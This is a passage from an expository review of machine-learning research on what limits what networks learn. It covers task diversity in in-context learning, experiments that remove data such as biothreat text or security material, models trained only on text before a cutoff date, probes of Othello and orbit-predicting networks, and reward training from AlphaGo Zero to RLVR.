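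Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found the same shift in two other tasks, one of which was to guess the mix of coloured balls in an urn from a series of draws. They explain it as a trade-off between loss and complexity. Memorising gives a lower loss but requires a more complicated solution, and the complexity grows with every rule or urn the network has to store. Networks tend towards simple solutions, so when the training data are varied enough, they use the general method for a time.

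At moderate levels of task variety, the networks first generalised and then, with longer training, went back to memorising. The training time before this reversal grew faster than the number of tasks. Raventós and colleagues had trained their small networks for four times as long without seeing the threshold move, but a finite run can't show that a network would never go back to memorising.

*Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (2024) derives mathematically when the shift happens in networks with a simplified form of attention. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that the shift still happens in simplified networks when the training tasks follow a pattern instead of being purely random, whatever tasks the network is then tested on.

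All of this concerns new tasks similar to the training tasks. A network trained on a thousand springs that all stretch between 2 and 3 centimetres per newton may learn little about one that stretches 9. According to *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025), training on many similar tasks can produce a specialised solution that works only on tasks like them. As the researchers spread the training tasks more widely, the networks switched to a solution that worked across the whole range, including parts they had never seen. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a mathematical example in which the error is negligible on a task that had no chance of occurring in training.

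It's not clear how far these numbers carry over to language. Raventós and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to divide a body of web text into tasks, let alone count them. And what the networks achieved is success on new problems but not transfer, because they used one formula throughout. (Textbooks with lopsided sets of exercises raise a similar problem for pupils.)

### Taking something out

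Another way to test what data contributes is to remove part of it and see what a model can rebuild from the rest.

Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, removed a rare grammatical construction from a training corpus and trained small language models on what was left. The construction, as in "a beautiful five days", puts "a" before a plural noun, which English doesn't normally allow. The models still preferred the correct form to scrambled ones such as "a five beautiful days" more often than chance, though less often than models that had seen the construction. Related phrases, such as "a few days", seem to have supplied part of the pattern, because removing those as well made the models worse at this.

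*Filtered Corpus Training* (Patil, Jumelet and colleagues, 2024) did the same for a wide range of constructions, comparing Transformers with an older type of network. The Transformers had a lower loss, meaning they predicted text better, but both types generalised about equally well, and surprisingly well, to the constructions they had never seen.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed documents that might help someone make a biological weapon from the training data and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on the rest. These models did about as well on general tests as models trained on unfiltered data, but much worse on questions about hazardous biology. Further training on up to 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text restored the missing knowledge only slowly. The models could still use such information when it was in the prompt, which suggests that they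 could understand the material but had not learned it.

The difference makes sense given what can be inferred from the remaining text. A speaker who knows "a few days" and "five days" has most of what they need to guess that "a beautiful five days" is possible. But which mutation makes a particular virus spread more easily had to be discovered in a laboratory, and it may not be identifiable from remaining text that covers only general biology. A more capable model might still work out more of the missing material than these fairly small ones did, but the experiment didn't measure how much more.

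Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, ran a much larger removal experiment before it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarises the company's account. During development, the model's ability to break into software kept rising, although nobody was training it to hack. Moonshot traced the ability to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the reward stage. It removed both from the training of the released version and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

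The company's hacking test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, a short hint and the finished program, and has to make the program run code chosen by the attacker. A version trained without the removals succeeded on 90.5% of tasks, compared with 81% for the released version and 33.3% for the earlier Kimi K3 (Constantin, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026).

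Removing the material doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released version still kept about five-sixths of the full version's gain over K3 (47.7 of 57.2 percentage points). This is most likely because general programming teaches most of the skills the test requires. Someone who understands how a program manages its memory can often see how it could go wrong, and the test provides the source code.

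The launch post by Kimi, Moonshot's product brand, describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of K3, so the model started with whatever K3 had already learned about security. Its results therefore don't show that a model can learn hacking with no hacking text at all. O'Brien and colleagues filtered their data from the start, which makes theirs a cleaner test of what a model can rebuild. Moonshot removed both text and tasks with rewards, so the 9.5 points don't measure the effect of removing text alone.

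### Models that stop at a date

The most ambitious way to remove training data is to leave out everything written after a certain year. If a model trained only on text from before 1905 worked out special relativity, it would be hard to argue that such models only recombine what people have already said.

Several groups have built models of this kind. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents one for Polish and lists others. Ranke-4B is a family of four-billion-parameter models with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946, trained on 80 billion tokens. TypewriterLM has 7.24 billion parameters and learned from 54 billion tokens of English from before 1913. Other models have recent cutoffs. For instance, economists want models whose training data contains no information about how the stock market later moved. *SciTBERT* (2026) offers a separate model of scientific text for every year from 2013 to 2025.

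Most of the testing so far has checked whether the cutoff holds, since a modern footnote or a wrongly dated book can carry later knowledge into the training data. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes two checks using 2,344 historical events. One measures how improbable a description of each event is under the model, which should rise for events after the cutoff. The other asks the model what happened and when, so that a correct answer about a later event reveals a leak. A model that could recall almost no history would also pass this second check, so, as the paper points out, the result means little unless the model can recall events from before the cutoff.

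The first check has problems too. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) tested a model of classical Chinese on chronicles that cover the years before and after 1840. The text became harder for the model to predict, but the change was gradual and began before 1840, partly because the court records in the model's training data stop in 1820. The text also became harder to predict for models without that cutoff.

Fewer experiments test whether a model can make discoveries that came after its training data. GPT-1900 comes closest, with prompts about the photoelectric effect and other puzzles. Part of the original discovery was picking these puzzles out of everything that was puzzling in 1900. Whoever chose the prompts already knew which puzzles had led to modern physics, so even a success would need careful interpretation.

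A failure would be even harder to interpret. Olmo 3's pretraining used up to 74 times as many tokens as Ranke-4B's. These historical models are weak even when tested on the past. In *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, the 13-billion-parameter Talkie-1930 was the best at judging which answers were authentic to the period, but the version trained to follow instructions scored 22.6 on knowledge, against 98.2 for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. If a model like that doesn't arrive at relativity, the reason could be its size or the amount of text it was trained on, so we would learn little about whether the text of 1900 was enough.

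An easier approach is to test an ordinary model on research published after its training data ends. *InquiTree* (2026) used a pool of 30 papers and found that AI agents did worse on the later ones. It concludes that current models can't yet reliably extend science beyond what they have read. But a model may do well on older papers because it remembers them, so the drop partly measures how much memory had helped. Some of the models also dated from early 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1. More recent agents have solved nearly all of TheoPhysEval's unpublished physics problems, although they could search the literature.

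### Absence, shared error and narrow coverage

Data can limit a learner because something is missing from it, because its sources all make the same mistake, or because its examples cover too small a range. More text of the same kind helps with none of these problems, and it can worsen the effect of narrow coverage, as it did for Raventós's networks below the threshold.

The absence of a fact or construction from the data is a data limit in the strict sense only if nothing in the remaining text points to it. Related constructions still provided evidence for "a beautiful five days", but the remaining text probably held little evidence for many of the facts that O'Brien and colleagues removed.

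When many people make the same error, their data often still contains the information needed to correct it. If most chess players fall for the same trap, a network trained to imitate their moves will make the same mistake. But game records also include the results, and players who fall for traps lose more often. An objective that scored moves by their results could use that information to correct the mistake. The imitator's failure would then be a limit set by the objective, even though the mistake came from the data.

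When the training data cover a narrow range of cases, the result depends heavily on the learner. Any finite set of springs is consistent with there being no others, just as the pupil's worksheets were consistent with dropping the hundreds. Raventós's networks handled new rules because they favoured a simple general method, which happened to be the right one in that experiment.

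## Whether models trained on sequences learn the rules behind them

Raventós's networks did well on new rules, but a good score doesn't show how a network achieved it. Researchers have to look inside a network or study how it learns something new to find out whether it has recovered the rules behind its data. They mostly do this with games and simulations, where they already know the rules.

Othello is one such game, in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if the new disc traps a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A written record of a game lists only the squares played, such as F4 or D6, not the colours or the flips.

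In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million such records of random legal play. Each square was a separate token, so the input didn't specify that C4 is next to C5, or that there was a board at all. On new games, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorising games can't explain this, because a network trained only on games that began with three of the four possible first moves still had an error rate of 0.02%.

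### Reading the board

After each move, every layer of Othello-GPT produces a list of 512 numbers. Researchers train a much smaller program, called a *probe*, to work out something from those numbers, such as whether square E6 is empty, black or white. Training the probe doesn't change Othello-GPT. The simplest kind, a *linear probe*, can only multiply each number by a weight and add up the results.

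Li and colleagues' linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares, not much better than their error rate of about 27% on an untrained network. Probes with an extra layer misclassified only 1.7% at best, compared with about 26% on the untrained network. Training had therefore led the network to encode the board in its activations, but apparently in a form that a weighted sum of those activations couldn't accurately recover.

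Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes had failed because of what they were trained to look for. When they trained a linear probe to identify the discs belonging to the player about to move, instead of the black discs, it classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly. A disc can be coded as +1 if it belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and the turn as +1 for Black and −1 for White. A disc is black when the product of these two numbers is +1, and no weighted sum of them can compute that product. A probe's failure may therefore only show that the researchers guessed the wrong format.

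A probe can also succeed on a network that has learned nothing. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, tried a version of Othello without flipping. Every game then fills the same chequered pattern in a different order, so a disc's colour follows from its square. Their probes read this board perfectly, even from an untrained network, because they only had to detect which squares were occupied. This is why a comparison with an untrained network matters. For Othello-GPT, probes read the board more accurately from the trained network than from an untrained one. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, report that seven different language models trained on the game also learned the layout of the board.

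### Changing the board

Even a well-checked probe shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers *intervene* by changing the network's internal numbers and observing how the output changes. Li and colleagues adjusted the numbers until their probe classified a particular white disc as black, then let the network finish its prediction. Using the altered board as the standard, they counted every illegal move it predicted and every legal move it missed as an error. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the intervention.

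The researchers also tried boards that no legal game could produce, and the network averaged only 0.06 errors. This is better evidence about rules than the probes provide. According to *MetaOthello* (2026), a common working definition of a world model is an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state. A network meets that definition if it represents where the discs are. But to predict the legal moves on an impossible board, it also needs something that works like the rule for legal moves.

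But Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. With few empty squares left, the network may be able to use shortcuts, such as checking whether an empty square has the right neighbours. Changing the network's representation of the board late in the game still changed its predictions, so it seems to use both the board and shortcuts.

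A failed intervention is harder to interpret. Brodjian and colleagues trained a network on a simulated world in which two discs drift across a plane, and each frame is a single row of 128 pixels. Linear probes recovered the discs' positions and speeds fairly well. But when the researchers used the probes to adjust the network's internal numbers and "move" a disc, the predicted frame hardly changed. They then trained a second small program to map disc positions to internal numbers, and replaced the network's own numbers with its output. This time the disc moved in the predicted frame. They suspect that the network predicts by shifting recent frames and making small corrections, without computing where the discs are in two dimensions.

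### Why predicting one move produces a whole board

At any point in a game of Othello, many of the discs have no effect on which moves are legal next. A network trained to predict the next token still learns to keep track of them, so this training teaches it more than the next token requires. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) explains how this happens.

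Take the numbers the network computes after move 20. Training can shape them in three ways:

- **Direct learning.** The error in predicting move 21 changes how the network computes them.
- **Pre-caching.** Through attention, the network can copy from these numbers when it predicts later moves. If a disc first matters at move 30, the error there also teaches the network to record it at move 20.
- **Circuit sharing.** The network uses the same parameters at every move. If it learns to track a disc because that helps at other moves, the same machinery also runs at move 20, whether or not it helps there.

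Direct learning, pre-caching and circuit sharing cover all the ways the loss can change the parameters. Rofin and colleagues trained a small Othello network, then repeated the run exactly and recorded how much each one pushed the network towards its final representation of the board. For discs that didn't affect the next legal moves, direct learning had no detectable influence. Pre-caching and circuit sharing both had a detectable influence, and the estimated effect of circuit sharing was larger.

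This also explains why the network's internal representation of the board is fragile. Direct learning helps the network represent discs that affect the next move, but not the others. The combined influence was roughly twice as large for the relevant discs (95% confidence interval 12.1 to 19.1) as for the others (4.4 to 10.1). Linear probes also read the relevant discs more accurately at every layer. These measurements come from one run of a six-layer network and cover only the 16 central squares, so the exact proportions may not hold elsewhere.

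Pre-caching matters for language too. When Rofin and colleagues blocked it in small models trained on children's stories, the loss rose from 2.53 to 3.29. The models still learned simple grammar, such as which words are nouns, about as well as models that could pre-cache.

Training adds up the loss over the whole sequence, so it rewards preparation for later tokens even without a multi-token objective. The argument that a next-token predictor learns only what the next token requires is therefore based on a mistaken description of the objective. As a by-product of the learner's architecture, circuit sharing also gives the network information at places where no prediction requires it.

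### Testing what a network learns next

A scientist who understands a system can usually answer a new question about it after seeing a few examples. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a test, the *inductive bias probe*, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They train a network a little further on a new task and look at how it generalises. Despite the test's name, it doesn't involve reading the network's internal numbers.

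For Othello, the researchers gave every board a random label, 0 or 1. They trained the network on 100 labelled move lists, recorded its labels for other lists, and repeated this 100 times with fresh labels. If the network organises games by their boards, it should always give the same label to two move lists that lead to the same board, and often give different labels to lists that lead to different boards. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a Transformer that had learned to predict moves scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. An untrained Transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84, so by this measure learning to predict moves hadn't helped.

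The network was worse at telling two boards apart when they allowed the same next moves (a score of 0.46) than when they allowed different ones (0.63). When the researchers trained a network to write out the whole board, it often got some discs wrong but still got the legal moves right. That fits Rofin and colleagues' finding about discs that don't matter for the next move.

But Vafa and colleagues also tried more natural questions, and the earlier training helped a great deal with those. The Transformer trained on moves correctly identified which colour had more discs 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started from scratch. The contrast may arise partly because random labels penalise a network for treating two boards that differ by one disc as similar, although doing so is sensible for most real questions about a board.

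The inductive bias probe lets researchers test a network without guessing how it stores the board, but they must still specify which world model they are testing for. The extra training also changes the network, so a poor result may come from how they did that training rather than from what the network had learned before.

### Good predictions and a nonsensical law of gravity

The most striking use of this approach concerns planets. Newton's law explains their elliptical paths by a force between two bodies:

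*F* = *G* × *m*₁ × *m*₂ / *r*²

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the two bodies, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would learn the force from the paths.

Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and turned the positions into 20 billion tokens. A Transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next positions. On new systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation (*R²* > 0.9999). When it predicted one step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that every planet stays where it is.

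The researchers then trained the network further to predict the force on a planet at each point of its orbit. For our solar system, they supplied 1% of the true forces, and the network predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test with 10,000 simulated systems, they used *symbolic regression*, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law implied by the network's predictions. They tried five samples and got a different formula each time. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × *m*₁)), and three of the five didn't include distance.

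A planet's orbit barely depends on the planet's mass, so the full strength of the force on it can't be worked out from the orbit alone. To allow for this, Vafa and colleagues rescaled the forces in the first test so that only their directions and relative strengths mattered. In the second, they gave the network two of the true forces from every system it had to predict. A simple method that started from the true positions, velocities and masses recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so the examples were enough for a learner that already had the right quantities.

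The five formulas show that the network hadn't arrived at Newton's law, but they don't show that it had five laws of its own. All the samples came from one network's predictions on the same test systems, so the formulas probably differ mainly because the search was fitting poor predictions. Still, the poor force predictions are enough to show that a network can predict orbits almost perfectly without a usable representation of gravity.

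### An ellipse or a force

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause of this failure and made three changes.

The first was to the format of the numbers. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a token. Bins 3,500 and 3,501 are neighbours in space, but the network starts with unrelated lists of numbers for them, as it would for two random words, and has to learn from data that they are close. When Liu and colleagues examined the trained network, the best linear reading of its tokens matched the true coordinates with an *R²* of only about 0.86. In that reading, a circular orbit appeared as four blurry clouds. With coordinates represented this poorly, the network can't easily calculate distances, let alone forces.

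They measured how this depends on the number of bins, *V*, and the number of training tokens, *D*, using a simpler one-dimensional wave:

1 − *R²* ≈ 0.52 × *V*^1.33 / *D*^1.15

Doubling the number of bins makes the map's error about 2.5 times as large, and offsetting this takes about 2.2 times as much data. The simplest remedy is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of bins.

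Vafa and colleagues had tried plain coordinates and found that they worked worse than bins. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to small errors that grew as the network predicted from its own output, until the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away. Their second change was therefore to add random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to cope with imperfect input. With this change, plain coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every amount of data they tried.

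The network still didn't represent the force accurately. The third change limited how many past positions it received, because two are enough to predict the next one with Newton's law. Suppose a planet circles a star at a distance of 1, in units where the star's pull there is also 1. Its first two recorded positions, 0.2 units of time apart, are (0.980, −0.199) and (1, 0). With no force, it would travel the same distance again in a straight line and reach (1.020, 0.199). The pull moves it 1 × 0.2² = 0.04 towards the star, to (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places.

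With a long record, a network doesn't need the force. It can fit an ellipse to all the earlier positions and continue along the curve. Liu and colleagues trained linear probes to find either the force or the measurements of the ellipse, and got these results:

| Past positions available | *R²* for the force | *R²* for the ellipse | Predictions of later positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | less accurate |
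| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | more accurate |

The network that represented the more fundamental quantity made worse predictions. Liu and colleagues attribute this to noise. A small error in one of two positions shifts the straight line through them and every later prediction, while fitting a curve through a hundred positions averages such errors out. A developer who chose the network with the better predictions would therefore choose the one that represents the ellipse.

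### What selects the solution

An ellipse and a force law can both predict an orbit, so the training task alone doesn't determine which a network will learn. Liu and colleagues conclude that the learner's inductive bias does, and they describe all three of their changes as biases, but their experiment only partly supports that conclusion.

Shortening the record changes the inputs and therefore the training task. A network that receives two positions can't fit a curve through a hundred. The network with the long record could have used either method, since it could have ignored all but the last two positions. But if fitting an ellipse works better with noisy data, the training objective favoured that method. Liu and colleagues also replaced the loss for choosing the right bin with the squared distance from the true position. Their results show that modest changes to the set-up can lead to a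 different solution, but they don't isolate the learner's part in it.

The probes also leave room for doubt. An *R²* of 0.9 is substantial, so each network also encoded a rough version of the quantity it supposedly lacked. Every star in these simulations had the same mass, so the force depended only on the planet's position. In Vafa's simulations the stars' masses varied, and a learner would need at least three positions, rather than two, to measure how strongly an unfamiliar star pulls. A linear probe also can't show that the network uses the force to make its predictions, or that it could apply the same law to a cannonball. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that had learned Newton's law would cope better with unfamiliar situations, but they did not test this.

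Even so, the orbit studies weaken a simple version of the claim that the task limits what a network can learn. Vafa's and Liu's networks both predicted the next position, but only Liu's learned to represent force, so the task alone doesn't explain why Vafa's didn't. Part of the problem was the learner. Vafa's network started without any information that neighbouring bins were close together, and 20 billion tokens weren't enough for it to learn a good map. Adding capacity doesn't always fix such a limit. Liu's network represented force best when it could use the fewest earlier positions, and Raventós's smaller network needed fewer rules than the larger one before it began to generalise.

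Another approach is to change the task so that a solution without the underlying structure no longer works. Brodjian and colleagues argue that a network has to keep only the smallest summary of the past that is enough to predict the future, and that this can contain less than the true state of the world. In one version of their drifting-disc world, they made the network fix its internal numbers before it learned from which angle it would have to draw the next frame, so the same numbers had to work for every angle. With frames of eight pixels, this raised the score for edits along the direction of a linear probe from 0.21 to 0.55, on a scale from −1 (the prediction matches the unedited world) to +1 (it matches the edited one). The gain disappeared when the network could look back at the earlier frames while drawing.

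*Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (Detkov and Thomson, 2026) reports a similar result in invented worlds where, for example, a step to the right undoes a step to the left. Networks trained to predict one step at a time learned the steps in their training data but only guessed at others that followed from the rule. When the researchers hid the intermediate places, so that the networks had to combine steps, accuracy on the unseen steps averaged 96% for three of the kinds of rule tested. Neither training method taught the networks that repeating a step often enough leads back to the start.

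More varied data might have the same effect. If the orbit networks had also had to predict falling stones and tides, ellipses would not have been enough, and a single law covering all three might have been the simplest solution. Neither orbit study tried this. Ordinary text covers far more than orbits, which may push language models towards more general solutions, but nobody can yet predict which solution a given network will learn from it. According to *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026), choosing an architecture or training method to suit a dataset is still largely trial and error.

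## Training by reward instead of by example

The networks that predicted orbits, Othello moves and chess games all learned from records made before training began. Reward training changes the data as well as the objective, because the model learns from its own attempts.

For example, a chess network that plays against itself for a reward can stop falling for a trap that catches most human players, because the bad move now makes it lose games. It also learns from positions that its own moves lead to, including many that don't appear in the records.

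### When a score adds data

A reward can also supply missing facts. The letters of Anna and Beth, the sisters three years apart, don't determine their ages. A program rewarded for guessing the ages correctly might try 40 and 37, then 12 and 9, and settle on 10 and 7 once that guess was rewarded. The limit came from missing data, which the rewards supplied, although it would look as if the new objective had lifted it.

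Rewarding a program for factoring numbers is different because the checker only has to multiply the proposed factors and compare the result with the original number, which requires no further information. If reward improves the program's factoring, missing data wasn't what held it back. More generally, if someone with enough time could have worked out the score from what the learner already had, the limit came from the objective or the learner, not the data.

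*Rejection fine-tuning* helps separate the effect of the objective from the effect of training on self-made data. The model writes attempts, a program discards the wrong ones, and the model trains on the rest by ordinary next-token prediction, so the data changes while the objective stays the same. Reward training on the same problems usually uses the wrong attempts too, by making them less likely. Comparing the two methods therefore comes close to changing only the objective, but rejection fine-tuning also leaves out the wrong attempts.

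### Go with and without human games

Go is a board game in which two players place stones to surround more territory than each other. The network in AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, first learned to imitate people by predicting their moves in about 30 million positions, and then improved by playing against itself. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one.

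*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games and started from the rules and random moves. Before each move, a search program used AlphaGo Zero's neural network to explore possible continuations, and usually found a better move than the network would have chosen alone. The network then learned to predict the search's choice and the winner of the game. As the network improved, the search found better moves for it to learn from.

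After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee 100 games to 0. A larger version, trained for 40 days, won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, a program that had first been trained on human games and had won 60 online games in a row against top professionals.

The 100–0 match doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because the two programs also had different network designs. The researchers therefore used human games to train another network with AlphaGo Zero's design. This network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, and at first it also played better. AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training, so learning to predict people's moves was evidently not the best way to improve at Go.

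Since the design was the same, the human-trained network's limit came from its objective, its data or both. We can't tell which from this experiment, because self-play replaced both. The rules determine who wins, so the scores added computation rather than new facts about Go. But AlphaGo Zero's network was still learning to predict moves, now from its own search instead of from a person. So we can't infer much about a network's limits from the fact that it "only predicts" unless we also know what it predicts.

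Go is also unusually well suited to training by reward. Every game has a winner, so even two players moving at random produce a win to learn from. A language model that attempts a hard mathematics problem may fail every time, so it has no success to learn from.

### One try or 256

*Reinforcement learning* is training by reward. When the reward comes from an automatic check, such as comparing the model's answer with a known one or running tests on its code, researchers call the method *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR. They agree that RLVR makes language models better at mathematics and programming, but disagree about whether it teaches the models anything new.

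Much of the dispute depends on a measure called *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* tries. If a model has probability *p* of solving a problem on each try, and the tries are independent, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model with a 1% chance per try has a pass@1 of 1%. Its pass@256 is 1 − 0.99^256, or about 92%.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used this measure to compare several families of models before and after reward training. The tests covered mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The rewarded models did better with one try, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of tries. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead of its rewarded version at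 128 tries.

Reward training can raise a model's score with one try per problem but lower it with many. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and after reward training it solves one 90% of the time and the other never. Its average score rises from 10% to 45% with one try, but falls from nearly 100% to 50% with 256 tries.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues took the 25 hardest problems that a base model had answered correctly on one test, read its reasoning, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. The pattern was similar in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. On a set of competition problems, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the rewarded model could.

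They conclude that reward training, as developers did it at the time, made models more likely to use reasoning they already had but added no new reasoning. This is the *sharpening* reading. As evidence, they report that the base model gave high probability to the reward-trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems.

They also tested *distillation*, in which a model trains by prediction on solutions from a stronger model. This raised the whole curve, including the part with many tries. A model of the same size could therefore learn to solve more problems, so the rewarded model was probably limited by the attempts it could produce itself rather than by its size.

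Even if the sharpening reading is right, the improvement matters in practice. Someone who gets 256 answers from a base model, one of them correct, still has to work out which one. Pass@*k* also can't be used to determine what a model "already has", because a model that gives every token some probability will eventually write any solution. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that their base models succeeded within realistic numbers of tries.

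### Learning to combine skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, suspected that earlier tests had missed new skills because the base models could already solve most of the problems. They invented a task that a model couldn't have encountered in pretraining, using 25 operations on strings of letters with meaningless names such as "func_16". One operation removes repeated neighbouring letters, so "ballet" becomes "balet". Another moves a set number of letters from the front to the back, so moving two turns "balet" into "letba". Doing both in a row is a two-function problem.

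An eight-billion-parameter Llama model first learned all 25 functions separately. It then received rewards for correct answers to two-function problems, without seeing a worked solution to one. The test problems combined functions that hadn't appeared in the reward stage. Accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on three-function problems and from 1% to 15% on four-function problems, although the model was never rewarded for combining more than two.

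Rejection fine-tuning on the same two-function problems reached only 15% on new two-function problems and at most 2.6% on three-function ones, compared with 64% and 27% for reward training. Both methods used the model's own attempts and the same checker, so self-generated data alone doesn't explain the gain.

The pass@*k* curves also differed from those of Yue and colleagues. On problems with one or two functions, the base model caught up as the number of tries grew, but on five-function problems, the rewarded model's lead widened from 4 percentage points with one try to about 25 with 1,024.

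By the definition used here, the skill of combining functions transferred modestly to Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle. A model that had learned the basic steps of Countdown solved about 17% of puzzles with three numbers. After reward training on combined string functions, with no further Countdown practice, it solved 35%. A model that had learned to combine string functions but not the basic steps of Countdown failed completely.

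*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler explanation for how new abilities can appear. If a problem takes five steps and a model gets each right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem about 0.24% of the time (0.3^5). If reward training raises each step to 70%, it solves the problem about 17% of the time (0.7^5). The model can now sometimes solve a problem that looked impossible, even though it has only improved at steps it could already do.

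Models were trained by reward on single operations in four invented systems of algebra, then tested on problems with two to five operations. Of the problems that the base models had failed in all 128 tries, the trained models solved 22.6% at least one time in eight, and averaged about 60% accuracy on those. Accuracy on whole problems closely followed the product of the accuracies on the separate steps. Some Llama and Gemma models also got worse at operations they had done well, because the training rewards a higher average and doesn't protect each skill.

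Wang and colleagues count this as a new capability, but by their own arithmetic, that depends heavily on the number of tries. A model that succeeds 0.24% of the time would probably fail 128 times in a row, but would have about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 tries. A defender of the sharpening reading would then say the model had the ability all along.

Yuan and colleagues' model had to learn to combine steps, whereas Wang's models mainly needed to make fewer mistakes in each one. When the researchers rewarded their model only for single functions, it got about 90% of those right. At that rate, it should have solved about 73% of three-function problems, but it scored near zero. It usually ignored one of the functions or misread how they fitted together. When rewarded for two-function problems, the model never ignored a function, and most of its remaining errors were in carrying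 out single functions.

Studies of mathematics also suggest that practising skills separately may not teach models to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), reward training made models good at individual skills, but they mostly failed when a problem needed two together, and their scores stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy. In *Composition-RL* (2026), models trained on pairs of problems, in which solving one required the answer to the other, got better at chains of three. A four-billion-parameter model scored 69% on these chains, compared with 40% after reward training on the original, unpaired problems, and a 30-billion-parameter model scored 78%, compared with 58%.

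### A test with known pretraining data

Llama had been trained on a huge amount of text before Yuan's experiment, including many nested functions in program code. It may already have been able to combine functions, and the experiment may only have prompted it to do so. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by training a small network from scratch on data they generated themselves.

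The network learned to rewrite strings of letters by fixed rules. For example, "ae" can become "c", and "bc" can become "a". To shorten "bae", the network first writes "bc" and then "a". It was pretrained only on single steps like these, then rewarded for reducing a long string to a given letter within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, going one step at a time took too many tokens.

On the two hardest levels, the pretrained network solved none of the 32 test problems in 1,024 tries each. After reward training, it solved some of them within 16 tries. It had begun using shortcuts, such as going from "bae" straight to "a", that never appeared in its pretraining. The reward didn't depend on whether the intermediate steps followed the rules, but most of the new shortcuts were valid. Rejection fine-tuning produced many more invalid ones. That method trains the network to copy every step of a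 successful attempt, including mistakes, while reward training also makes steps less likely if they are more common in failed attempts than in successful ones.

This is good evidence against the idea that reward only selects complete solutions the model could already write. But the hardest problems were hard because of the token limit, not because they needed new rules. A network with more room could have worked through them one step at a time. Reward taught this network a more efficient method, which is a narrower achievement than solving a problem that no known method could solve.

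The method also depended on the pretraining data. When one shortening step rarely followed another in that data, the network developed almost no shortcuts. Adding more shortening steps didn't help unless they came in sequences.

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment by training the language model Qwen3-4B to simplify logical circuits. One shortcut it learned was to drop "or (*Y* exclusive-or *Y*)" from an expression, since *Y* exclusive-or *Y* is always false. Training had neither demonstrated nor required this shortcut, but the model applied it correctly in seven of nine test circuits.

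### How often a model must already succeed

A common form of reward training has the model try each problem several times and compares each attempt with the group's average:

push on an attempt = (its reward − average reward) / spread of the rewards

Here the spread is the standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are right and earn 1 each, the average is 0.25 and the spread is 0.43. Each right attempt gets a push of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every push is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that a model therefore learns nothing from the problems it most needs to learn from.

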